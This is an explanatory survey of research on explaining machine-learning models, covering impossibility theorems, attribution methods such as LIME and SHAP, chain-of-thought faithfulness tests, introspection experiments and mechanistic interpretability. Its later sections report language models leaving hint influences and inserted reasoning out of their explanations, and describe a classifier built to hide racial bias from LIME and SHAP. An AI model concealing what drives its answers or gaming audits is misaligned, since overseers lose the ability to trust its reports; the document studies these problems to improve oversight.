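Explaining a model's behaviour in one region is never harder than explaining the whole model, because an explanation of the whole model also covers that region. Rao argues that it is usually far easier. This is clearly true when the region is so small that the output hardly changes, because one number is enough to describe the output. For larger regions, Rao divides the region into boxes but does not count the bits needed to store the output for each box, so the proof does not show how much easier the task becomes.

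### Complete explanations of complex outputs

Suzuki and Wang's theorem, from May 2026, also covers systems whose output is partly random, such as language models and image generators. It connects the length of an explanation to how well the system performs and how complex its task is.

Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives the output y given the input x. The perplexity of y is 1/Q(y|x), and its log-perplexity is the base-2 logarithm of that number. If a system gives the right output half the time, that output has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of one bit. Lower values for the right output mean better performance. Perplexity here refers to the whole output, although language-model developers often average it over the words of a text.

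C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it has x to work with. An explanation e is *completely faithful* for the input x if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. If e has |e| characters and each takes up to L bits, then

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The constant c is the same for all systems, inputs and outputs. The same inequality holds on average, where E stands for the average over inputs X and their right outputs Y:

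E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

The average log-perplexity plus the average explanation length must be at least the expected complexity of the right output, apart from small terms.

The reason comes from data compression. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can compute how likely each output is, and so give short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. The right output gets a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this code, with a few extra bits to mark where one ends and the other begins, form a program that produces the output. Their total length therefore can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

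Suppose the right output has a complexity of 100,000 bits and the system's log-perplexity is 20,000 bits. The explanation must supply the other 80,000 bits. Plain English characters take 7 bits each, so the explanation needs about 11,400 characters, ignoring the constant. Reading it would take about ten minutes at the speed Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute. An explanation in ordinary prose would be longer, because prose is predictable and its characters carry much less than 7 bits of information each.

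An explanation of everything a system does can take years to read. A model's weights and the code that runs them are a completely faithful explanation of the model. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even after compression to 4 bits per parameter, so reading it would take about seven years.

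### What complete faithfulness leaves out

A system that recites a long, complex poem when given the poem's title is a good test of the definition. Because the title is short and the system gets the poem right, a complete account of what it does with that title has to contain the poem in some form. But someone who asks why the system produced these words already has the poem, so "It memorised the poem during training and is repeating it" would be a short and useful answer. That answer isn't completely faithful, because nobody could work out the words of the poem from it.

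A completely faithful explanation can also be useless. The lending network has only two verdicts, and a program that prints "refuse" is tiny, so C(y|x) is close to zero and the inequality allows explanations of almost any length. If the refused applicant learns only that the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20 per cent and that hers is 23, the explanation of her case is completely faithful because the verdict follows from it, but she still doesn't know why the network arrived at 23. The definition requires only that someone be able to recompute the system's behaviour, which they can do without knowing the reason for it.

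The bound can be stronger for a rule that covers many applicants. One can treat the records of 10,000 borrowers as a single input and the list of who repaid as a single output, whose complexity can be up to about 10,000 bits. But if repayment were as random as coin tosses, even the best possible model would have a log-perplexity of 10,000 bits, and the bound would not require the explanation to contain any information. The bound requires a long explanation only when the model correctly predicts things that no short program could. Suzuki and Wang recognise that log-perplexity might come close to the complexity of the output, but they show that it does not always do so.

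Nobody can compute the expected complexity, so it is hard to establish whether real tasks are complex enough. Suzuki and Wang point out that computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program writes well. They call this a hypothesis. The failure to find such a program is some evidence that none exists, but the self-taught game player shows that a very large network can have a short description.

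Suzuki and Wang conclude that a system that performs well on a complex task cannot have an explanation that is both readable by people and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations are always incomplete. That is sensible for chatbots, but it claims more than the theorem proves for a model with two possible outputs. They leave open how long a partly faithful explanation must be and what changes if programs have to finish in a reasonable time, although these cases matter most to people who use explanations.

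### Attribution scores and guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that many popular feature attribution methods, which assign scores to a model's inputs, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about the model.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a baseline, such as the average applicant. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of separate parts, the method's scores for the model are the sums of its scores for those parts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, have both properties.

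Two models with a single input x show how such scores can fail. The baseline is x = −1, and the case to explain is x = 1.

| | f(x) = x² − x | g(x) = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, x = −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of x | −2 | −2 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.1 |

With only one input, completeness requires x to receive the whole difference of −2, so x gets the same score in both models. But raising x slightly from 1 increases the output of f and decreases the output of g. Any fixed rule for predicting the direction of this change from a score of −2 would therefore be wrong about one of the models. If the output measured the risk of default, an applicant who knew only the score could not tell whether raising x would help her.

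Linearity requires a method to score each part of a sum as it would score that part alone, which extends the problem to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, as a result, for some questions about a model's behaviour, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. They measure a rule by adding the probability that it detects a behaviour when the model has it to the probability that it correctly reports the behaviour's absence when the model lacks it. For a coin toss, this sum is 1.

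The theorem assumes that the range of possible models is moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks. It must be possible to change how the model behaves near the input without changing how its output at the input compares with the baseline. Linear models can't do this. If a linear model multiplies x by a weight w, the score is w times the distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows the distance can recover w and predict the effect of any change in x.

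None of this shows that the scores usually mislead people about trained networks. The score alone can't rule out f, but someone could rule it out if they knew from other evidence that the network's output always falls as x rises. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. Here, one more run at x = 1.1 tells the two models apart. The score of −2 is still correct as a measure of how much of the difference from the baseline is due to x.

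### The cost of finding reasons

Even when there is a short reason for a model's decision, a computer can take too long to find it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if computers can answer questions about its decisions with less computation. They study models that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer.

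One of their questions is how few facts would have to change to reverse the verdict. Another is how few facts are enough to guarantee it, whatever the other facts are. The three-criterion points score shows how different the answers can be. The refused applicant has 64 points and needs 100. Changing any one criterion to its best value would take her past 100, so the smallest change is one fact. But no two of her facts guarantee a refusal, because the third could still take her past 100. For example, even with her poor scores for address and credit card, a perfect record on enquiries would bring her to 137. It therefore takes all three facts to guarantee the refusal.

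Barceló and colleagues work out how the time needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model. "Quick" in the table means that this time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

| Question | Trees and similar diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the verdict? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts force the verdict? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
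| What is the smallest set of facts that forces it? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the possible applicants with these facts would get a yes? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Such a method would prove that P = NP, which is unlikely. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but showing that none exists may require a long search. For example, one accepted applicant is enough to show that the facts they share with a refused applicant do not force a refusal, but showing that there is no such exception may require a search through every possible applicant. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay slow even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. The #P-complete problems involve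 counting solutions and are probably harder still.

So neural networks are never easier to explain than the other two types, and they are usually harder. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. In a linear model, each fact shifts the verdict by a fixed amount, so a computer can rank the facts by their effect and hold the strongest ones constant until the rest can't change the outcome. In a tree, a fact that matters on one branch may be irrelevant on another, so no single ranking works. Counting, however, is quick for trees. For linear models it is hard only if the weights have many digits, so a computer can count quickly when the weights are small whole-number points such as SCHUFA's.

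*Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports the same divide for the related problem of finding how many facts could change at once without changing the model's decision. A lender could use the answer to tell an applicant that it would have refused her even if she had lived at her address for longer. Computers can solve the problem quickly for linear and tree-like models, but it is NP-complete for neural networks.

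Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the precision of the weights is limited and a further unproved assumption about complexity classes holds.

"Hard" here describes how the amount of computation grows for the most difficult models of each type. If the loan network had 23 yes-or-no inputs, there would be about 8.4 million possible applicants, and an ordinary computer could try them all within minutes. With 300 inputs, there would be more possible applicants than atoms in the observable universe. Even then, a particular trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and they do not claim that the amount of computation is the right way to define interpretability. A reason with three facts is equally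 easy to read however long the computer took to find it.

### Readable rules with hidden reasons

Trees and lists of rules have a reputation for explaining themselves. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, show that finding reasons in them can be hard too. Suppose a lender works through these rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the applicant has a new credit card and a new address, refuse.
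2. If she has no new credit card but has made a recent enquiry, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with a new card, a new address and a recent enquiry meets the first rule, so the lender refuses her. Doing without the card would not have helped, though she might conclude from the first rule that it would, because the second rule would then have applied. Her address and enquiry are enough to force the refusal, although no rule mentions the two together. Such combinations are easy to see with three rules but can be very hard to find with several hundred.

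A computer can find a reason by starting with all the applicant's facts and dropping them one at a time, putting a fact back if the remaining ones no longer guarantee the verdict. It ends with a reason from which nothing more can be dropped. This is quick for a decision tree, because each check only involves following the branches that fit the remaining facts and seeing whether they all end in the same verdict. But dropping the facts in another order might have led to a shorter reason, and finding the shortest one is hard even for a single tree.

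For a list of rules, the check is hard because some rare applicant might match none of the rules that lead to a refusal. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding even a reason with no unnecessary parts is hard for rule lists, including lists in which every rule is short. Finding the smallest change that reverses the verdict is also hard for rule lists, though it is quick for a tree. Large groups of trees that decide by majority vote are hard to explain too, even if every tree is small.

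Their analysis also identifies easier cases. It uses parameterized complexity, a way to test whether one feature of a problem, such as the number of rules, causes the explosion in computing time. For rule lists, the number of rules is such a feature, so a computer can find the shortest reasons efficiently if the list has few rules, even if the rules are long. It can also do so for voting trees if the trees are both few and small.

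These results complicate the definition of an interpretable model as one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Anyone can follow a long rule list for one applicant by reading down to the first rule that fits, but if the applicant is refused, finding the fewest facts that explain the refusal may still be infeasible for a computer.

### What the theorems rule out

Rao's gap theorem rules out perfect explanations that are simpler than the model. Suzuki and Wang's inequality rules out short, completely faithful explanations of systems that do well at sufficiently complex tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a particular use of attribution methods that are both complete and linear. If standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP hold, the results on computational complexity rule out efficient ways of finding certain kinds of reasons in every model of a given type.

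None of these proofs rules out useful partial explanations. For example, a lender can tell an applicant that the network would have approved her without her newest credit card, and can check this by running the network once more with that card removed from the input.

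## Experiments that test explanations against known causes

The theorems allow for explanations that are partial but useful, and only experiments can show whether existing methods produce them. Researchers usually can't check an explanation against the true cause, because nobody knows why an opaque model gives most of its outputs. They get around this by creating the cause themselves. For example, they can train a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow, confirm that it calls any animal in snow a wolf, and see whether the explanation identifies the snow as the reason.

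This design is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. If a classifier is known to rely on the snow, an explanation that points to the animal's ears is wrong. An explanation that points to the snow shows only that the method worked on that classifier, and the method could still fail on one whose cues are unknown. Planted causes also tend to be simple, because researchers have to control them, whereas a network that predicts loan defaults may depend on combinations of facts that nobody has thought of.

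### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image most affect a network's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes how to make one for a class such as "dog". A program calculates how much the network's score for that class would change if the red, green or blue value of any one pixel changed very slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights. For each pixel, the program keeps the largest of the three changes in the score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and displays the pixels with the largest changes as the brightest.

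Such a map shows only the effect of tiny changes. If the network already classifies an image as a dog with near certainty, a tiny change to any pixel may make no difference, even though painting over the dog would. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against the winner's 29.9, although they had not trained their network on object locations. But locating objects doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the network, because a map that highlights the dog would look right even if the network had relied on the dog's lead.

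LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), requires only the ability to run the model. It first divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts removed, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The copies closest to the original count most in the fit, and only a few parts, perhaps ten, may have a weight. The weighted sum is a surrogate model that imitates the original near one input, and its weights are the explanation. LIME can't express a reason that doesn't belong to particular parts, so a list of patches can't show that a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tones.

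Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read, which used at most ten words to classify any book or DVD review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. This was a fairly easy test, since some of the classifiers were weighted sums of words, the form that LIME fits. LIME also exposed a fault in a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right about 94 per cent of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, 99 per cent of them about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent.

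*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Suppose the loan network's estimate for the refused applicant depended only on her new credit card and her recent enquiries. To simulate not knowing one of these facts, SHAP replaces it with values from other applicants' records and averages the network's outputs.

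| Facts taken from her own record | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8% |
| Credit card only | 8% |
| Enquiries only | 19% |
| Both | 23% |

If SHAP adds the card first, the estimate stays at 8, and the enquiries then raise it by 15 points. If it adds the enquiries first, they raise the estimate by 11 points and the card adds another 4. SHAP averages over the two orders:

card: (0 + 4) / 2 = 2

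enquiries: (15 + 11) / 2 = 13

The scores add up to 15, the difference between her estimate of 23 and the average of 8. All 23 of the network's inputs would give millions of combinations of known and unknown facts, so programs usually use a sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of splitting an output into a sum that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Even so, the scores can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if an input changed. The table shows that with a more typical card her estimate would average 19, which is under the lender's limit of 20 per cent. Subtracting the card's 2 points from 23 leaves 21, which wrongly suggests that the lender would still have refused her. The score of 2 is correct,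 but it averages in a case where her enquiries are unknown, which is irrelevant to what would happen if she changed her card.

### Networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

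The simple gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a network. Judging maps by eye is risky because a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

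Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It multiplies each pixel's influence by how much the pixel's value differs from a baseline, such as black, so the bird remained visible in the map after several layers had been randomized. However, the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. Someone looking only at the bright areas could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for an explanation.

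*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how general these results were, using tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both simple gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of an untrained network. So guided backpropagation does not always ignore the network. But most photographs have one main subject, and a map that highlights it could come either from what the network learned or from the outlines in the picture.

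### Watermarks that mean nothing

In 2019, researchers applied an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a network that distinguished horses from cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common on one kind of picture than the other. This became a well-known example of an explanation exposing a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it as a shortcut.

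Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first set used the clue. When shown a random dog and a random cat from that set, these networks gave the dog the higher dog score 92 per cent of the time, but this fell to 79 per cent on photographs where watermarks were equally common on both animals.

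Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the 2019 settings, to the same test photographs with and without a watermark. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. The presence of the mark accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the mark as a clue or as noise accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent.

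How the computer stored the colours also affected the results. Clark and colleagues reversed the scale so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, which left the pictures unchanged. Networks trained on these files were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the marked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't.

Some of the highlighting may still have correctly shown what influenced the networks' outputs. Networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when half the test photographs had one, so the watermarks did affect them. But a developer looking for shortcuts wants to know whether a network learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and the maps barely showed which networks had learned this. The 2019 researchers were right about the watermark because they also checked how it was distributed across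 the photographs.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a graded version of this design. The researchers add a coloured block to between 0 and 100 per cent of each class's training images, in steps of 10, and train a separate classifier at each step. As the classifiers come to rely more on the block, a faithful method should give less importance to the objects in the pictures. This test is harder to pass by accident than one with a single planted mark, because a method that always highlights the most striking thing in a picture would not reflect the change.

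### A biased classifier with innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real case. SHAP may combine one defendant's age with another's criminal record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building a classifier that judged real defendants in the COMPAS data purely by race. When a record looked artificial, the classifier instead used an invented feature unrelated to race.

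LIME's explanations ranked the invented feature as the most important for every defendant in the test. For one defendant, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0 after the change, while that of the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42. In SHAP's explanations, race was no longer the most important feature for 84 per cent of the defendants. A similar classifier that judged German loan applicants by gender misled LIME in 91 per cent of cases and SHAP in 85 per cent. However, the version built to mislead SHAP matched the openly biased classifier's verdicts for only 91 per cent of the defendants, and a classifier built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP.

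Few developers would build such a classifier, but the result also matters for models that aren't designed to deceive. LIME and SHAP partly describe how a model treats cases it will never encounter in use, and training does not teach a network to handle those cases sensibly. Comparing the classifier's predictions for real defendants by race, the kind of remedy Krishnan favours, would have revealed the bias immediately.

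*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that its newer method did better than LIME and SHAP on classifiers designed to mislead those two, picking out the sensitive feature as the most important one. The classifiers were not designed to mislead the new method, so the comparison favours it.

### When methods disagree

When people have no planted cause to check an explanation against, they often compare several explanations and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools. Almost all of them routinely used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against it.

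Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. On a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 highest-ranked words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, had almost no correlation over individual pixels.

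Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, just as the lender could correctly name two different main reasons for the same refusal. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. But users seldom choose a method because it answers their question. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

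Measuring faithfulness directly does not always settle whether an explanation is faithful, because there are several ways to measure it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output drops after removing the features that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how far the output drops after removing all the other features, so a smaller drop is better.

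Suppose a network uses a borrower's missed payment, high debt and short job history to estimate a 50 per cent risk of default. One explanation attributes the estimate to the missed payment, and another attributes it to the debt.

| | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with only this fact | 30% | 15% |
| Estimate without this fact | 45% | 35% |

The missed payment scores better on sufficiency because it keeps the estimate closer to 50 on its own, but the debt scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the estimate more. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies cases like this, where two measures of faithfulness rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders, and points out that they are a practical problem for developers and auditors.

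Removing a feature also means putting something in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods for images depends heavily on the replacement. If a tester blacks out each method's highest-ranked pixels, a method that favours bright areas will seem to have found something important, while blacking out a black cat will hardly change the picture.

### How the methods did in 2026

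Artificial images avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can remove part of an object and the picture will still look normal. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used simple black-and-white images of birds assembled from parts such as wings and beaks. They removed one part at a time, ran the network again, and took the change in its output as the true importance of that part. They compared the explanations with these values.

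The best of the six methods tested on images scored 0.38 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, and the worst, LIME, scored 0.29. A second measure tests whether a method ranks the important areas above randomly chosen ones, and guessing would give 0.5. LIME scored 0.93, SHAP scored 0.85, and the other four scored between 0.50 and 0.57. LIME and SHAP did well on the second measure because they first divide the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background. They were much worse at identifying which part of the bird mattered.

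The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP. Removing the refused applicant's facts one at a time would give 4 points for her card and 15 for her enquiries. SHAP correctly gives 2 and 13, because it also counts what each fact adds when the other is unknown. The researchers also allowed SHAP only 25 samples per image. Neither point explains the results of the methods that did about as well as random guessing.

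*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar test on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers changed each feature directly and compared the effect with its SHAP score. Larger scores went with larger effects, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.26 to 0.28. The scores did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

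Attribution can still help find faults, as when LIME led Ribeiro and colleagues to one that a separate test confirmed. But the 2026 tests give little reason to accept an attribution that nobody has checked by changing the input in question and running the model again.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) points out that accurate predictions show that a model's outputs match events, and faithfulness shows that an explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works the way the world does.

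### Reasons in words

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary language. But the same opaque network produces both the answer and the explanation, and a model trained on human writing can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. In early experiments, researchers put a bias into the prompt that pushed the model towards a certain answer, then asked it to explain its choice. The models generally justified the answer on other grounds and didn't mention the bias, according to a summary of the results in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

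Later experiments used hints. The researcher first asks a multiple-choice question on its own, then asks it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to (A), the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies this design to 12 models and six kinds of hint, and defines the result as

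faithfulness rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / all influenced responses

Suppose a model changes its answer to 30 out of 100 questions when it is given a hint, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 cases. The faithfulness rate is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. The other 70 questions are excluded because there was no influence to report. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a few of the 30 changes may have had nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning that left it out would be accurate in those cases. Researchers therefore check that models switch to the hinted answer more often than to the others.

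Reasoning models write long chains of thought, often separate from the answer they show the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 such models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

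The thinking text acknowledged the hint in about 88 per cent of these cases and the answers in about 33 per cent. The rate for the thinking text is much higher than in the earlier hint experiments that *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, where models acknowledged the hint in only a minority of their reasoning. The rates varied widely between models and kinds of hint, so no single figure describes language models in general. They also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A strict judge would not accept a chain of thought that mentions the professor's opinion and then gives an unrelated reason for choosing (A).

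Hint tests may be harder to run on newer models. According to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on LessWrong, the AI company Anthropic has written in the reports accompanying its models that these tests no longer work because the models no longer use the hints. The post argues that the tests mostly still work. If a model ignores a hint, there is no influence from the hint for its reasoning to disclose, so the test can't show whether the model would disclose some other influence.

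People do badly in comparable experiments. In studies that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines unfaithful reasoning in prompts without planted hints. The researchers searched models' written solutions for blatantly illogical steps presented as sound. After human checks, they counted such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. When they showed each model its own flawed solutions in a separate session, it classified a step in every one as clearly illogical.

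The researchers take this as a sign that the stronger models are aware of their errors. The evidence is weaker than in the hint experiments, because the true cause of the answer is unknown. A model might notice a mistake only when it rereads its answer, as a student might.

### Reasoning text as a scratchpad

A chain of thought can leave things out and still contain much of what led to the answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests treating a chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a tool. A model can use the text as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or remembering a series of steps.

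On this view, how much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on the task. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, because copying takes no working out. In a long calculation where each step needs the result of the one before, a model that cannot hold everything internally has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see. Hint tests may therefore exaggerate how much is missing from the written reasoning on difficult problems. They are still a fair warning about influences that need no working out, such as a preference for one kind of applicant.

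*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answer, rather than only justifying it afterwards. Researchers inserted sentences into a model's chain of thought and let it continue, and the insertions reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models seldom mentioned the inserted reasoning, though they did so more often if it was plausible than if it was extreme. For extreme insertions, the disclosure rate of one large model, Qwen3-235B, was only 17.9 per cent.

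The inserted sentences were a known cause, and the chain of thought contained them, but the later explanation usually did not. Reading a model's chain of thought would therefore often reveal more about how it reached an answer than asking it afterwards. The hint experiments show that the chain of thought can also be incomplete, so the stronger test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

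### Can models report their internal states?

Researchers have also tested whether language models have special access to their own internal processes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which one model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggested that it had information a second model could not get from the first one's behaviour alone. In another experiment, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The overview calls the evidence mixed overall.

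A model's correct description of itself is weak evidence by itself that the model can introspect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the usual type of language network. This is true, but the model may say it only because it learned to in training. Models can also misdescribe how they did a calculation. Lindsey therefore uses concept injection, in which the researcher adds a pattern of activity associated with a concept to the running network and asks the model whether it detects anything unusual. The injected pattern is a known cause, so the researcher can test whether the model's report depends on it.

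Lindsey counts a model's report on its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and would have been different had the state been different. The state's influence on the report must also stay inside the network. A model fails this condition if it writes something odd, reads it back and concludes that something is wrong, because any outside reader could draw the same inference from the text. Finally, the network must represent the fact about its own state before it puts that fact into words.

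Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that earlier experiments do not meet such standards. In one kind of experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the models could have succeeded without access to their hidden states. In the other kind, models had to detect whether someone had tampered with their internal states. They could not reliably distinguish tampering from changes to the input, which suggests that they detected something unusual but not where it was.

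*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) answers part of this criticism. Its researchers changed the network's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, so the text could not have supplied the clue. The reports still changed with the hidden states, which is evidence that some information about internal changes causally affects a model's words. To find out whether the model can also distinguish an internal change from a strange input, researchers would have to trace the change through the network to the report.

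## Attempts to work out what happens inside neural networks

Hint tests and attribution scores relate a network's outputs to its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned, using its weights and the outputs of its units. Researchers call the units neurons and their outputs activations. They have had their most complete successes with small networks, and one of the best-known of these networks does addition.

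### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. If a sum reaches 113, one subtracts 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

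The network learned to represent numbers as rotations of a pointer. Suppose the pointer turns 14/113 of a full circle for every unit. Turning it 100 units and then 50 leaves it in the position for 150. That is also the position for 37, because the extra 113 units make exactly 14 full turns. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113.

The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine. Writing w for the angle per unit, here 2π × 14/113, its middle layers combine the two numbers a and b using identities from school trigonometry:

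cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last part of the network then scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

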